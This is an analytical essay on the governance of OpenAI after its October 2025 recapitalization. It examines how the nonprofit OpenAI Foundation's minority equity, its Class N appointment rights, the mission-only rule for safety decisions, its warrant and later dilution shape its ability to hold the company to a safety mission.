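# Whether a nonprofit with a minority stake can hold an AI developer to a safety mission

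## How a charity can control a company it mostly does not own

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, consists of a charity and a business. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others set up the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in 2015 as OpenAI, Inc. The business, OpenAI Group PBC, develops and sells the AI models. Both have the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Since October 28, 2025, the Foundation has owned about a quarter of the business and has had the sole right to appoint its directors. Investors and employees own the rest, and most of them hope for a return. If the arrangement works, it is because company law allows a minority owner to choose a company's directors.

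### Votes and money

A share in a company is a bundle of rights. Some are financial, such as a part of any dividend and of the proceeds if somebody buys the company. Others give the holder power, most importantly a vote on who sits on the board of directors. The board hires the chief executive, who runs the company, and approves the largest decisions. In the simplest kind of company, every share carries the same rights, so a holder with 26% of the shares gets 26% of any money paid to shareholders and 26% of the votes, and the other holders can outvote it whenever they agree.

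A company can separate control from equity (a share of the company's value). Its certificate of incorporation, or founding document, can create several classes of shares with different rights. Suppose a company has 100 ordinary shares and one special share. The special share pays no dividend and would fetch nothing in a sale, but its holder alone names the directors. That holder controls the board without having an equity stake, while the ordinary shareholders own all of the company's value but cannot choose any directors.

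According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company's equity, worth about $130 billion, when the recapitalization closed. (The recapitalization, in October 2025, exchanged OpenAI's old ownership interests for ordinary shares in the new company.) Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. These figures imply a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft's slightly larger stake doesn't let it appoint any directors. That right comes with a separate class of stock, Class N, which only the Foundation holds. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board keeps its sole power of appointment for as long as the Foundation holds this stock, and only that board can decide to give it up.

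Press accounts have often confused ownership with control. Gioino (2026) wrote in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the nonprofit had ceded 74% of control. In The Conversation in February 2026, Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, also inferred from the nonprofit's 26% stake that its board had in effect given up nearly three quarters of its control.

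Ebrahim was right that the charity lost control, but its percentage of shares is no guide to how much. In November 2023, when the charity's board governed the entire business, press reports put the charity's equity at about 2%, on top of a claim to any profits above a cap. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI employees, lawyers and others, opposed the restructuring. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares that 2% with the charity's new 26%. If equity measured control, the charity's control would have grown thirteenfold. The campaign judges that it shrank, from authority over the management of the whole business to power over safety decisions and over who sits on the board.

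### Whose interests the directors must serve

The value of the right to choose directors depends on what those directors may or must do in office. Directors have fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit, and the kind of organization determines who that is.

In an ordinary company, the directors owe loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders. Courts give them a lot of room to judge what will make the company valuable in the long run, so a board can usually defend spending on safety or reputation as good for that value. It would have much more trouble defending a decision to give up profits permanently for the benefit of humanity.

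A charity has no shareholders. OpenAI's 2015 founding certificate, attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), rules out capital stock, irrevocably dedicates the organization's property to its charitable purposes and forbids it to pass income or assets to private persons. The directors owe their duty to the charitable purpose. In an open letter of April 2025, Not For Private Gain (2025) cited the leading Delaware case, *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets." The beneficiaries of OpenAI's purpose are all of humanity, who cannot all appear in court, so the state attorneys general act for them.

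A public benefit corporation, the PBC in the company's name, sits between the two. It is a for-profit company whose certificate names a public benefit, in this case the mission. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) explains that Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the public benefit, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the interests of the shareholders. The statute sets no weights, and Ebrahim points out that the board decides how to weigh these interests, which is the main weakness of the form as a safeguard. A board could plausibly say it had balanced them whether it delayed a product for the public's sake or shipped it for the shareholders' sake.

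If the structure stopped there, the Foundation's directors would owe their whole duty to the mission but would appoint company directors who only had to weigh it alongside other interests. Not For Private Gain pointed out in May 2025 that the directors of a PBC would have no primary duty to the mission unless the company's certificate changed the default.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware then obtained such a change for one class of decisions. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' money or any other interest. Under this mission-only rule, a director can work under two different duties in a single meeting, balancing the mission with other interests when setting a subscription price but considering only the mission when judging whether a new model would help criminals break into hospital networks. Many decisions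 will look like both, such as setting a launch date that leaves two weeks for testing instead of six, and for those much depends on who decides what counts as a safety issue.

### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

The founders chose a charity in 2015 because they did not want a commercial company, particularly Google, to be the one to build artificial general intelligence. Fortune (2015) reported that technology figures, including Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, had joined to put $1 billion into the project. Donations eventually totaled $130.5 million, according to Not For Private Gain.

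That was nowhere near enough. OpenAI says this was because progress turned out to depend on computing power. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computation to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier. To raise more money, the charity's board created a subsidiary in 2019, OpenAI LP, that could take investment. The charity controlled it, and investors' returns were capped. Investors and employees signed agreements that OpenAI's obligation to its Charter, a published statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

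When OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary was new, somebody asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, why it was not a public benefit corporation. Brockman answered, in a post that Not For Private Gain quotes, that OpenAI had needed to write its own rules, and he named a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control for the nonprofit. Six years later, OpenAI adopted the public benefit corporation form. The caps on returns are gone, but the overriding duty to the mission survives for safety and security. The charity now exercises control mostly by choosing directors.

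The need for investment also drove this second change. According to OpenAI, many potential investors turned it down because the old structure did not offer them ordinary equity, and those who did invest made near-term changes to the structure a condition. Ebrahim adds that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would become debt unless the company converted to a more conventional form.

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that a new public benefit corporation run the business. The nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. It would have owned shares in the company but, by Not For Private Gain's reading, would have lost control of it and had no more say than any other minority shareholder.

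Law professors, Nobel laureates and former employees opposed the plan in the open letter of April 2025, which argued that no sum of money could advance the charity's purpose as much as control of a leading AI company. More importantly, the two attorneys general were reviewing the deal. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Ten days later it assured California that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the company's directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason.

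OpenAI and Delaware give slightly different but compatible accounts of why OpenAI reversed course. In its letter to California, OpenAI credited its board's deliberation and talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the new plan to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general. The board that was supposed to guard the charity's control had proposed giving it up, and it took at least some outside pressure to preserve it.

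California signed its memorandum with OpenAI on October 27, 2025, and Delaware announced its statement of no objection the next day. These two documents, the restructuring agreements, list the conditions on which the attorneys general allowed the recapitalization, which closed on October 28.

### What the mission says, and the missing word "safely"

The purpose in OpenAI's 2015 certificate was rather modest. OpenAI would fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, the technology would benefit the public, and OpenAI would seek to release it as open source "when applicable." An amended certificate of April 2020 contains the present purpose, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In its Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." It also wrote that it would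 try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. On this reading, OpenAI could serve its mission by slowing down, or even by letting someone else finish building AGI.

The word "safe" appears in the Charter but not in the one-sentence mission, and this became the subject of a public dispute in early 2026. American charities briefly describe their mission on an annual tax return, Form 990. On its forms for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." On its 2024 form, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, it gave only the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity.

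Ebrahim, who noticed the change, took it as a sign that OpenAI now ranked profit above safety, and argued that it would be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal."

The textual evidence for Ebrahim's reading is weaker than the headlines suggested. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the forms year by year and found that "safely" did not appear in the mission line until 2022, although OpenAI had used "safe AI technology" since 2016. OpenAI still wrote of AI that "safely benefits humanity" further down the form whose mission line lacks the word.

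More important, under the California memorandum the directors are bound by the mission in the charity's certificate of incorporation, not the one on its tax form. The certificate's mission stays as it was, and the company's mission must be identical to it. Altman signed the tax form three weeks after that agreement, but a tax form can't amend a certificate. Willison notes that the form's mission line does have some legal weight, since the tax authority can use it to judge whether a charity deserves its exemption.

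Part of Ebrahim's worry remains. The short statement of the mission doesn't explicitly promise safety, so anyone who wants to enforce such a promise has to find it elsewhere. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as including the safe development and distribution of the technology, the company has to publish the Charter as its guiding principles, and the mission-only rule explicitly mentions safety and security. These are probably enough to defeat an argument that safety lies outside the mission. They are less help in deciding how much risk the mission allows, which the word "safely" wouldn't have settled either.

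The form also dropped the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return," a change that got less attention and arguably deserved more. The Foundation is still a charity and needs no profit. But the company's directors now have a legal duty to weigh shareholders' returns in every decision outside safety and security, so the phrase would no longer describe the business accurately.

So the Foundation's 26% stake is a poor measure of its power over the company. The Foundation can choose the company's directors, halt a model's release through its own board's Safety and Security Committee, and block the company from changing its mission or selling itself. It has no veto over prices, products, lobbying or fundraising, and can influence them only through its choice of directors. Even its strongest powers may go unused if the overseers are too close to the company, learn of a danger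 too late, or face too much pressure from investors and staff. OpenAI's board met such pressure when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, and it took him back within days.

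## Whether control matters more than equity

Not For Private Gain, an open letter published in April 2025, opposed selling control of OpenAI at any price. A charity that relieves poverty can do its work with anybody's money, but OpenAI's charity exists to make artificial general intelligence turn out well for everyone, which depends on decisions such as how long to test a model and whether to release it. Whoever controls a leading developer makes those decisions. The letter argued that a charity could give them up for money and still do a lot of good, but would no longer be doing the job its donors paid for.

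The letter describes a hypothetical nonprofit whose mission is the safe development of nuclear technology. In 1943 it controls the Manhattan Project, and it sells that control to a business to pursue other charitable work. Even at a fair price, the sale would leave the safe development of the technology to somebody else.

In principle, the charity could use the money to buy influence back, but the letter said that nobody could any longer buy as much influence as the charity already had. Prices since then support this. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* reports that some investors valued Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, at about $1.5 trillion shortly before it went public in November 2026. At that valuation, half of Anthropic would cost about $750 billion, several times the value of what the charity owns. The independent trust that elects most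 of Anthropic's board would also limit the influence of any buyer who had that much money.

In December 2024 OpenAI said its plan would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history, but the plan would only have exchanged the charity's existing claim on OpenAI's profits for shares. Control was a separate asset, and the plan put no price on it, so the charity might have received nothing for giving it up.

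OpenAI dropped that plan, and the Foundation kept real powers. The argument is still relevant to any powers that investors ask the Foundation to trade away in future, and to whether it will use its current powers when doing so costs money.

### The case for the money

In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs the Foundation's board, wrote that the recapitalization gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives." Under the old structure, most of the nonprofit's potential wealth was a claim on profits above a cap, which would have paid out only after OpenAI had made its investors extremely rich. The timing matters because defenses against AI-enabled biological threats, for example, are worth much more if somebody builds them before the threats appear.

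The charity had been doing little with its own money. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when the new for-profit subsidiary took over most of the work. It made $7.6 million of grants in 2024. A campaigner for control would say that the charity's main activity was governing OpenAI, but the strength of that argument depends on how well it governed.

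The evidence in the April letter also weakens its case for charity control. The letter argued that OpenAI couldn't be trusted without a charity in charge, citing reports that the company had rushed safety tests to meet a release date and had broken a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team. All of this happened while a charity was in charge, with fuller legal authority than the Foundation has now. If control didn't prevent those things, a skeptic can reasonably prefer a laboratory or a health dataset, which does some good whether or not a board is willing to confront its chief executive.

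I think the best reply is that control can be valuable even if it is rarely used. Suppose the Foundation has a one in twenty chance, over the next decade, of stopping a release that would have done $1 trillion of harm. That chance alone is worth $50 billion, twice the Foundation's largest grant pledge. I invented the probability and the amount of harm, and if the chance were one in a thousand, the grants would be worth much more. The disagreement is mostly about that probability, which depends on the people in charge and the pressure on them. A veto can also help without being used, if managers prepare releases more carefully because they expect hard questions.

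OpenAI's staff also argue that money protects the value of control. *Writeup of OpenAI Forum event with Jason Kwon and Joshua Achiam* reports Kwon saying that access to computing power decides whether a company drives the technology or is "just one of the companies doing so." A charity that controls a developer nobody uses has little influence over how AGI arrives. Not For Private Gain had answered a version of this argument in April 2025, objecting that it depends on humanity being better off if OpenAI reaches AGI first, whereas OpenAI's own Charter describes a situation in which the company should stop competing and help a rival. Both points seem right to me. The Foundation needs the company to stay near the frontier, but that need can't justify everything the company does to stay there.

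Grants also create a conflict of interest. In a November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain warned that the Foundation might avoid funding research that exposes risks in OpenAI's models, and might favor job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT. Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the Foundation's work on AI resilience, is a co-founder of OpenAI. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that people tend to look at whether the wealth serves a charitable purpose, but that it is equally important whether the product does.

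### What the charity gave up for its 26%

The size of the charity's stake changed a lot during the negotiations. It began at about 2%, plus all profits above the caps. In January 2025 the press reported that the charity might receive about $30 billion. This was 19% of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation from the previous October, or 9% of the $340 billion valuation at which it was then reportedly raising money. In September 2025, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) put the promised stake at more than $100 billion. The final stake was 26%, worth $130 billion.

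This looks like a steady improvement only if one ignores the caps on investors' returns. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and that anything beyond this went to the nonprofit. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the caps' details, so outsiders can't calculate exactly what the nonprofit lost, but a made-up example shows roughly how the trade works.

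Say the caps let everyone together receive $1 trillion, of which the charity got 2%, and the charity got everything after that. Compare this with a plain 26% share:

| Total profits paid out | Charity under the old terms | Charity with 26% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $1.32 trillion | $340 billion | $343 billion |
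| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new terms are much better for the charity if OpenAI becomes merely very successful, and much worse if it becomes by far the most valuable company in history. OpenAI used to say it expected the second outcome. When it introduced the caps in 2019, it wrote that if it succeeded, it would bring in orders of magnitude more than it would owe to investors and employees.

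This explains why some critics thought 26% was far too little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, complained that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests and was also losing valuable control rights. Transformer cites an earlier post in which Mowshowitz argued that a deal at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with over half of the shares. OpenAI's answer, quoted in Not For Private Gain's May letter (2025), was that the caps had made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but didn't in "a world of many great AGI companies." If competition holds profits below the caps, the charity gave up a claim that would probably have paid nothing. I don't see how anyone could be confident of this either way.

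The only outside offer for all the charity's assets, including its control of OpenAI, came in February 2025, when a group of investors led by Elon Musk bid $97.4 billion. The board rejected the bid unanimously, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was not for sale.

Musk's $97.4 billion bid was more than three times the $30 billion that the press had reported a few weeks earlier. The bid is good evidence that $30 billion was a low price for everything the charity had, but weak evidence about how much of the value lay in control. The charity's assets also included the right to profits above the caps, which might account for much of the $67.4 billion difference. Musk was also an unusual buyer, since he owned a competing AI company, was suing OpenAI, and offered to withdraw the bid if OpenAI gave up its conversion. A high public offer also made it awkward for OpenAI to compensate the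 charity with much less.

It may have had a more lasting effect. A week later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights, partly to fend off a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain points out that such rights commonly entrench founders. The Foundation now has special voting rights, which would protect OpenAI's managers from a hostile buyer just as well as they would protect the mission.

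### What a safety delay costs the charity

In a simple model, holding more equity does not always make a charity better able to protect its mission.

Suppose OpenAI has a new model ready, and holding it back for more safety work would reduce the company's value by L = $10 billion. The charity controls the decision and owns a fraction s of the company. The delay would cost the charity s × L and the other owners the rest.

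| Charity's stake | Cost to the charity | Cost to everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $0.2 billion | $9.8 billion |
| 26% | $2.6 billion | $7.4 billion |
| 100% | $10 billion | $0 |

Suppose the charity values the delay's benefit to the public at B dollars. If it weighs this against its own loss, it delays the release whenever B is greater than s × L. If B is $1 billion, a charity with a 2% stake delays the release, but one with a 26% stake doesn't. If B is $5 billion, both delay it, but a charity that owned the whole company would not.

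Whoever controls the developer loses little money by being cautious if their stake is small. In this respect the old charity, with its 2%, was better placed than the Foundation, which would lose thirteen times as much from the same delay. But the charity also had a claim on profits above the caps, so if it expected enormous profits, it would have had a great deal to lose from a delay that threatened them.

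When the nonprofit's stake is small, though, investors and employees cover the other $9.8 billion of the cost. That gives them a strong reason to resist, and they will resist harder the more of the cost they bear.

Scholars of corporate law mostly regard this gap as a danger. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019), examined people who control a company through shares with extra votes while owning little of its equity, typically founders and their families. The smaller a selfish controller's stake, the more harmful the decisions they will find worthwhile, because they bear less of the loss. For example, a founder with 5% of the equity would gain from a decision that costs the company $100 million but brings the founder $10 million personally, since the founder's share of the loss is $5 million. With a 20% stake, that share would be $20 million,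 and the founder would not make the decision.

Bebchuk also signed the April 2025 letter, which defended control by a charity with a reported 2% of the equity. There is no real contradiction, because a founder can pocket the benefit of a decision that hurts investors, while a charity can't, and the benefit of a safety delay goes to the public. But investors lose the same amount either way. The charity's ability to impose such losses for the public's benefit makes it a good guardian, but it also makes the company harder to finance, since investors would probably anticipate the losses and pay less for their shares, or demand changes before investing at all. OpenAI says that this is what happened.

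The model relies on the strong assumptions that the people who decide are loyal to the charity and count only its share of the loss. If they think of themselves mainly as directors of a company, they will count all $10 billion, and the charity's percentage will make no difference. This is a serious possibility, because nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Any personal interests of the directors would add another term to the model.

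Under the mission-only rule, however, the company's directors should give the Foundation's $2.6 billion loss no weight in a safety decision, just as they should ignore Microsoft's loss, because the Foundation is a shareholder too. The size of the stake matters for safety decisions only because people may not follow this rule perfectly. Breaking it is easy to rationalize, since $2.6 billion would pay for a lot of medical research. A director might come to see the loss as a loss to the mission, and would then say that no other interest is involved.

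No such rule applies outside safety and security. Not For Private Gain pointed out in its May letter that a director whom the nonprofit elects to a public benefit corporation has the same duty to balance interests as one whom investors elect. If the nonprofit fires a director for putting profit first, the replacement will have the same duty in the same circumstances and may have to make the same choice.

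I have also treated the $10 billion as a pure loss, but a delay can save the company money. If releasing the model now carries a 5% risk of an accident that would cost the company $100 billion, the delay avoids an expected loss of $5 billion, and its net cost falls to $5 billion. At a 10% risk the delay has no net cost, and a purely selfish shareholder should support it. In such cases, a larger stake gives the charity more reason to be careful. Equity and caution conflict over harms that fall on people outside the company and don't affect its share price, which are the harms a safety mission most needs to cover.

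### The warrant

Besides its shares, the Foundation holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's share price rises enough. OpenAI presents the warrant as a way for the Foundation to benefit if the company does very well. It partly replaces the Foundation's earlier claim to profits above the caps.

Accounts of the warrant's condition differ. Taylor's announcement mentions only "a valuation milestone." Not For Private Gain describes a tenfold increase in value within 15 years, which suggests that the Foundation collects as soon as the price reaches that level. But OpenAI's structure page says that the Foundation will receive the additional equity if the share price has increased more than tenfold "after 15 years," and that the amount depends on how far the price exceeds the set level "at expiration (15 years)." I take this description as correct because it is the most detailed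 and comes from the company that issued the warrant. On that reading, the price is tested only once, in about October 2040. If it passed ten times its starting level in 2032 but fell back to eight times by 2040, the Foundation would get nothing from the warrant.

A tenfold rise over 15 years averages 16.6% a year. The condition applies to the share price, so the company's total value must rise more than tenfold if it keeps issuing shares. From a starting value of about $500 billion, it would need to reach nearly $6 trillion, counting the shares it appears to have sold since.

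Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when caution would be better for the public, and that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions about releases. The warrant's exact terms reduce this concern but don't remove it. Suppose the company is on course for a share price of 10.5 times the starting level in 2040. A six-month delay in 2027 costs the Foundation nothing under the warrant if the company fully recovers. If the company stays six months behind its old path permanently, the share price reaches only about 9.7 times the starting level by the test date, and the warrant is worthless. The warrant therefore penalizes a delay that lets a competitor take a permanent lead, the kind of delay people at an AI company tend to fear.

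The warrant also rewards risk. Suppose the choice is between a cautious plan that is certain to multiply the share price by nine and a gamble with an even chance of multiplying it by sixteen or by two. Both average nine, so the Foundation's ordinary shares have the same expected value under either. But the warrant pays only if the gamble succeeds, and it adds no loss if the gamble fails. I find this more troubling than the effect on speed, because a safety overseer's job is largely to refuse gambles of this kind.

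How much this matters depends on how many shares the warrant covers, which OpenAI hasn't published. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which listed $140.2 billion in equity at the end of 2025 and rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares. Those rights are presumably the warrant. If so, it made up about a sixth of the Foundation's wealth, which is significant but much less than the ordinary shares.

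### A fortune in one company

Together the shares and the rights were worth $167 billion, which made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. The Foundation had begun 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

The OpenAI Foundation's spending is still very small next to its assets. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that it gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits in 2025, as part of a $50 million program for community organizations. The $40.5 million is about one four-thousandth of its year-end assets. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience, without saying when it would spend the money. In March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion within a year for life sciences, AI resilience, and the effects of AI on jobs and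 on children's mental health.

The Foundation seems to be keeping the March pledge. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), reported in December 2026 that the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last until the middle of the century. The Foundation isn't a private foundation, so it is exempt from the American rule that private foundations distribute roughly 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be over $8 billion here. The argument that a large endowment does certain good therefore rests partly on a forecast that the Foundation will spend the money.

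Nearly all of the endowment is also in one company, whereas most large charities spread their investments so that no single failure can ruin them. If OpenAI's share price halves, the Foundation loses nearly half of its wealth. A disaster caused by an OpenAI model would probably make the share price collapse just when the Foundation's work on AI resilience was most needed.

Taylor describes the link as a strength because the nonprofit can give away more as the company succeeds. But every safety measure that slows the company down also reduces the grants. As the Foundation hires staff and takes on grantees, more people with good causes will depend on OpenAI's growth. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) found that leaders of other nonprofits worry the structure blurs the line between philanthropy and corporate power.

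As a remedy, the Foundation could sell ordinary shares and keep its Class N stock, which carries the right to appoint directors. If it sold half of its ordinary shares, its part of the $10 billion loss in the model would halve, and it would have money that didn't depend on OpenAI. But it would have fewer votes to protect the company's directors from removal by other shareholders, and it would have to find buyers for a huge block of shares in a company that isn't yet public.

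### The stake since October 2025

Dilution has already been reducing the Foundation's percentage without any sale. When a company issues new shares to investors, everyone else's fraction shrinks. OpenAI (2026) announced on March 31 that it had raised $122 billion in commitments, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money. That valued the existing shares at $730 billion. If the Foundation owned 26% of those and bought none of the new ones, its share fell to 26% × 730/852, or about 22.3%.

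The Foundation's actual share was probably a little higher at first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* reports that $35 billion of Amazon's investment depends on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. Without that $35 billion, the Foundation's share comes to about 23.2%.

A table of OpenAI's owners that circulated online in April lists the Foundation's stake as 25.8%. According to Parameter, the table appears to be compiled from public filings and private share trades. I would give that figure little weight, because it is hard to reconcile with a sale of new shares on this scale unless the Foundation received some too.

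OpenAI raised a smaller sum in its next round, $15 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars pour une valorisation de 1 250 milliards* (2026) describes that valuation as the value before the new money. The round diluted the Foundation's stake by another quarter of a percentage point. I estimate that it now holds 22% to 23%, before counting the warrant or any new shares for employees.

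Dilution hasn't reduced the value of the Foundation's stake. The Foundation owned 26% of a company valued at $730 billion just before the March round, and 22.3% of one valued at $852 billion just after it. Both stakes were worth about $190 billion, because the new investors paid for their shares. At November's valuation the stake is worth about $280 billion, more than twice its value at the recapitalization.

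More dilution is likely. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that the company will use up $45 billion this year and another $40 billion in 2027, much of which it will have to raise. In the model, each round slightly reduces what caution costs the Foundation, whose share of a $10 billion loss has already dropped from $2.6 billion to about $2.2 billion. Each round also adds investors with a financial reason to oppose caution.

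The US government could become a minority shareholder in OpenAI. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, relays a Financial Times report from July 2026 that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake, then worth about $42.6 billion. Altman reportedly suggested that other leading AI developers contribute equal stakes to a vehicle like a sovereign wealth fund, and argued that giving the public a financial interest would be the best way to share the gains from AI. The plan would probably need approval from Congress, according to Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*.

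Unlike a funding round, a gift of new shares would bring in no money. At November's valuation, it would reduce the Foundation's stake to around 21%, a loss of about $14 billion. The gift is also a modest substitute for the caps, which would have given the public, through the charity, all profit above a certain level.

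## The power to appoint and remove directors

The Foundation's right to choose the company's directors comes from its Class N stock, so funding rounds can shrink its stake without affecting that right. Donovan reports in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* that the company's certificate of incorporation authorizes 17,870,000,001 common shares. The one share beyond 17,870,000,000 is probably the Class N stock. Bracy and Orson Aguilar (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, describe a single special share that the Foundation holds in addition to its ordinary shares.

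Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, explained in Engadget's *OpenAI's new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* why a special class of stock is safer than a large block of ordinary shares. A charity with most of the votes controls the board only until the company issues enough new shares to others. If the Foundation had started with 51% of the votes and no Class N stock, the March 2026 funding round alone could have cut its share to about 44%, and the other shareholders could then have elected their own board. Dorff preferred a class of stock with the right to elect a majority of the directors, and Class N goes further by letting its holder appoint all of them.

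### Who appoints and who removes

The Foundation has no shareholders to elect its directors. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*, OpenAI's January 2016 bylaws let a majority of the charity's board add or remove members, so the board chooses its own successors. Not For Private Gain (2026) counted ten Foundation directors in September. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also joined that month (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*), which makes eleven. If the board still acts by simple majority, six directors can decide who sits on the company's board.

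The company has nine directors, all of whom also sit on the Foundation's board. The newest are David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run the banks Nubank and BNY and joined both boards in July 2026. Investors did not vote on either of them.

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation's board has the "sole power" to appoint the company's directors but only "the power" to remove them. Other shareholders can also remove directors, but the conditions make it difficult.

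If the Foundation gave up its Class N stock, it would lose its power over appointments and its right to block six kinds of corporate action. It would keep its ordinary shares, but with 22% of the votes it could not elect a board if the other owners opposed it. The memorandum sets no test for giving up the stock beyond the directors' general duty to the mission, though the Foundation would probably have to notify California's attorney general first. An investor who wanted control of OpenAI would have to persuade six members of the Foundation's board to give up the stock.

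### The six actions that need the Foundation's approval

While the Foundation holds Class N stock, the company needs its written approval before it can:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend Article III of its certificate, which contains the mission and the mission-only rule;
- sell itself or a material part of its assets, or agree to a "deemed liquidation event," an investors' term for a deal, such as many mergers, that the company's certificate treats as if the company were closing down and paying out its owners;
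- issue more Class N stock;
- give any share, new or existing, a vote on the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B common stock;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N stock.

The last three items protect the Foundation's power over the board from attempts to get around it. Without them, the company could issue more Class N stock to an investor, give the ordinary shares a vote in board elections, or merge into a shell company whose certificate had no Class N stock. The memorandum addresses the merger case by covering changes made "by way of merger."

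The word "disproportionately" leaves a gap, since a change that harms all shareholders equally would not need approval under the sixth item. The exception for Class B stock leaves another, because the company can issue these shares to pay for an acquisition, and can authorize more of them, without the Foundation's approval. If it bought another business with new Class B shares worth a tenth of its own value, a 22% stake would fall to 20%. The directors who approved the purchase would be the Foundation's appointees, so the danger is mainly that they are careless about the Foundation's position or want to weaken it.

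All six powers let the Foundation block actions by the company, such as rewriting its mission, but none lets the Foundation make the company test a model for longer or cancel a product. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the company had taken any of the six actions without approval, and reported that the company had not amended its certificate since the restructuring.

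### How shareholders can remove a director

Under the certificate, shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote. In its November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain explains that shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On the present board of nine, that means three directors a year. Only the Foundation can fill the empty seats.

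The Foundation's ordinary shares help it defend its appointees if they carry a vote on removing directors. Not For Private Gain says they do, citing the certificate's article on the subject. The memorandum offers less direct evidence. It exempts Class B shares from a ban on new votes over directors, which would be unnecessary unless they carried such a vote. Since only the Foundation appoints directors, this is presumably the vote on removal, or else one that would take effect if the Foundation gave up its Class N stock.

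OpenAI says all its equity holders own the same type of traditional stock, which supports counting every share equally, but the certificate also authorizes about 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series. In the calculation below, each share has one vote and the threshold is two thirds of all votes. If some investors' shares can't vote, the Foundation's position is stronger than calculated here.

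Suppose the Foundation holds a fraction f of the votes and uses them all to defend a director. The other shareholders hold 1 − f and need two thirds of all votes to remove the director, so they must cast a fraction (2/3) ÷ (1 − f) of their own votes for removal.

| Foundation's part of the votes | Part of the other votes needed to remove a director |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 67% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 20% | 83% |
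| 22% | 85% |
| 26% | 90% |
| More than one third | Removal is impossible |

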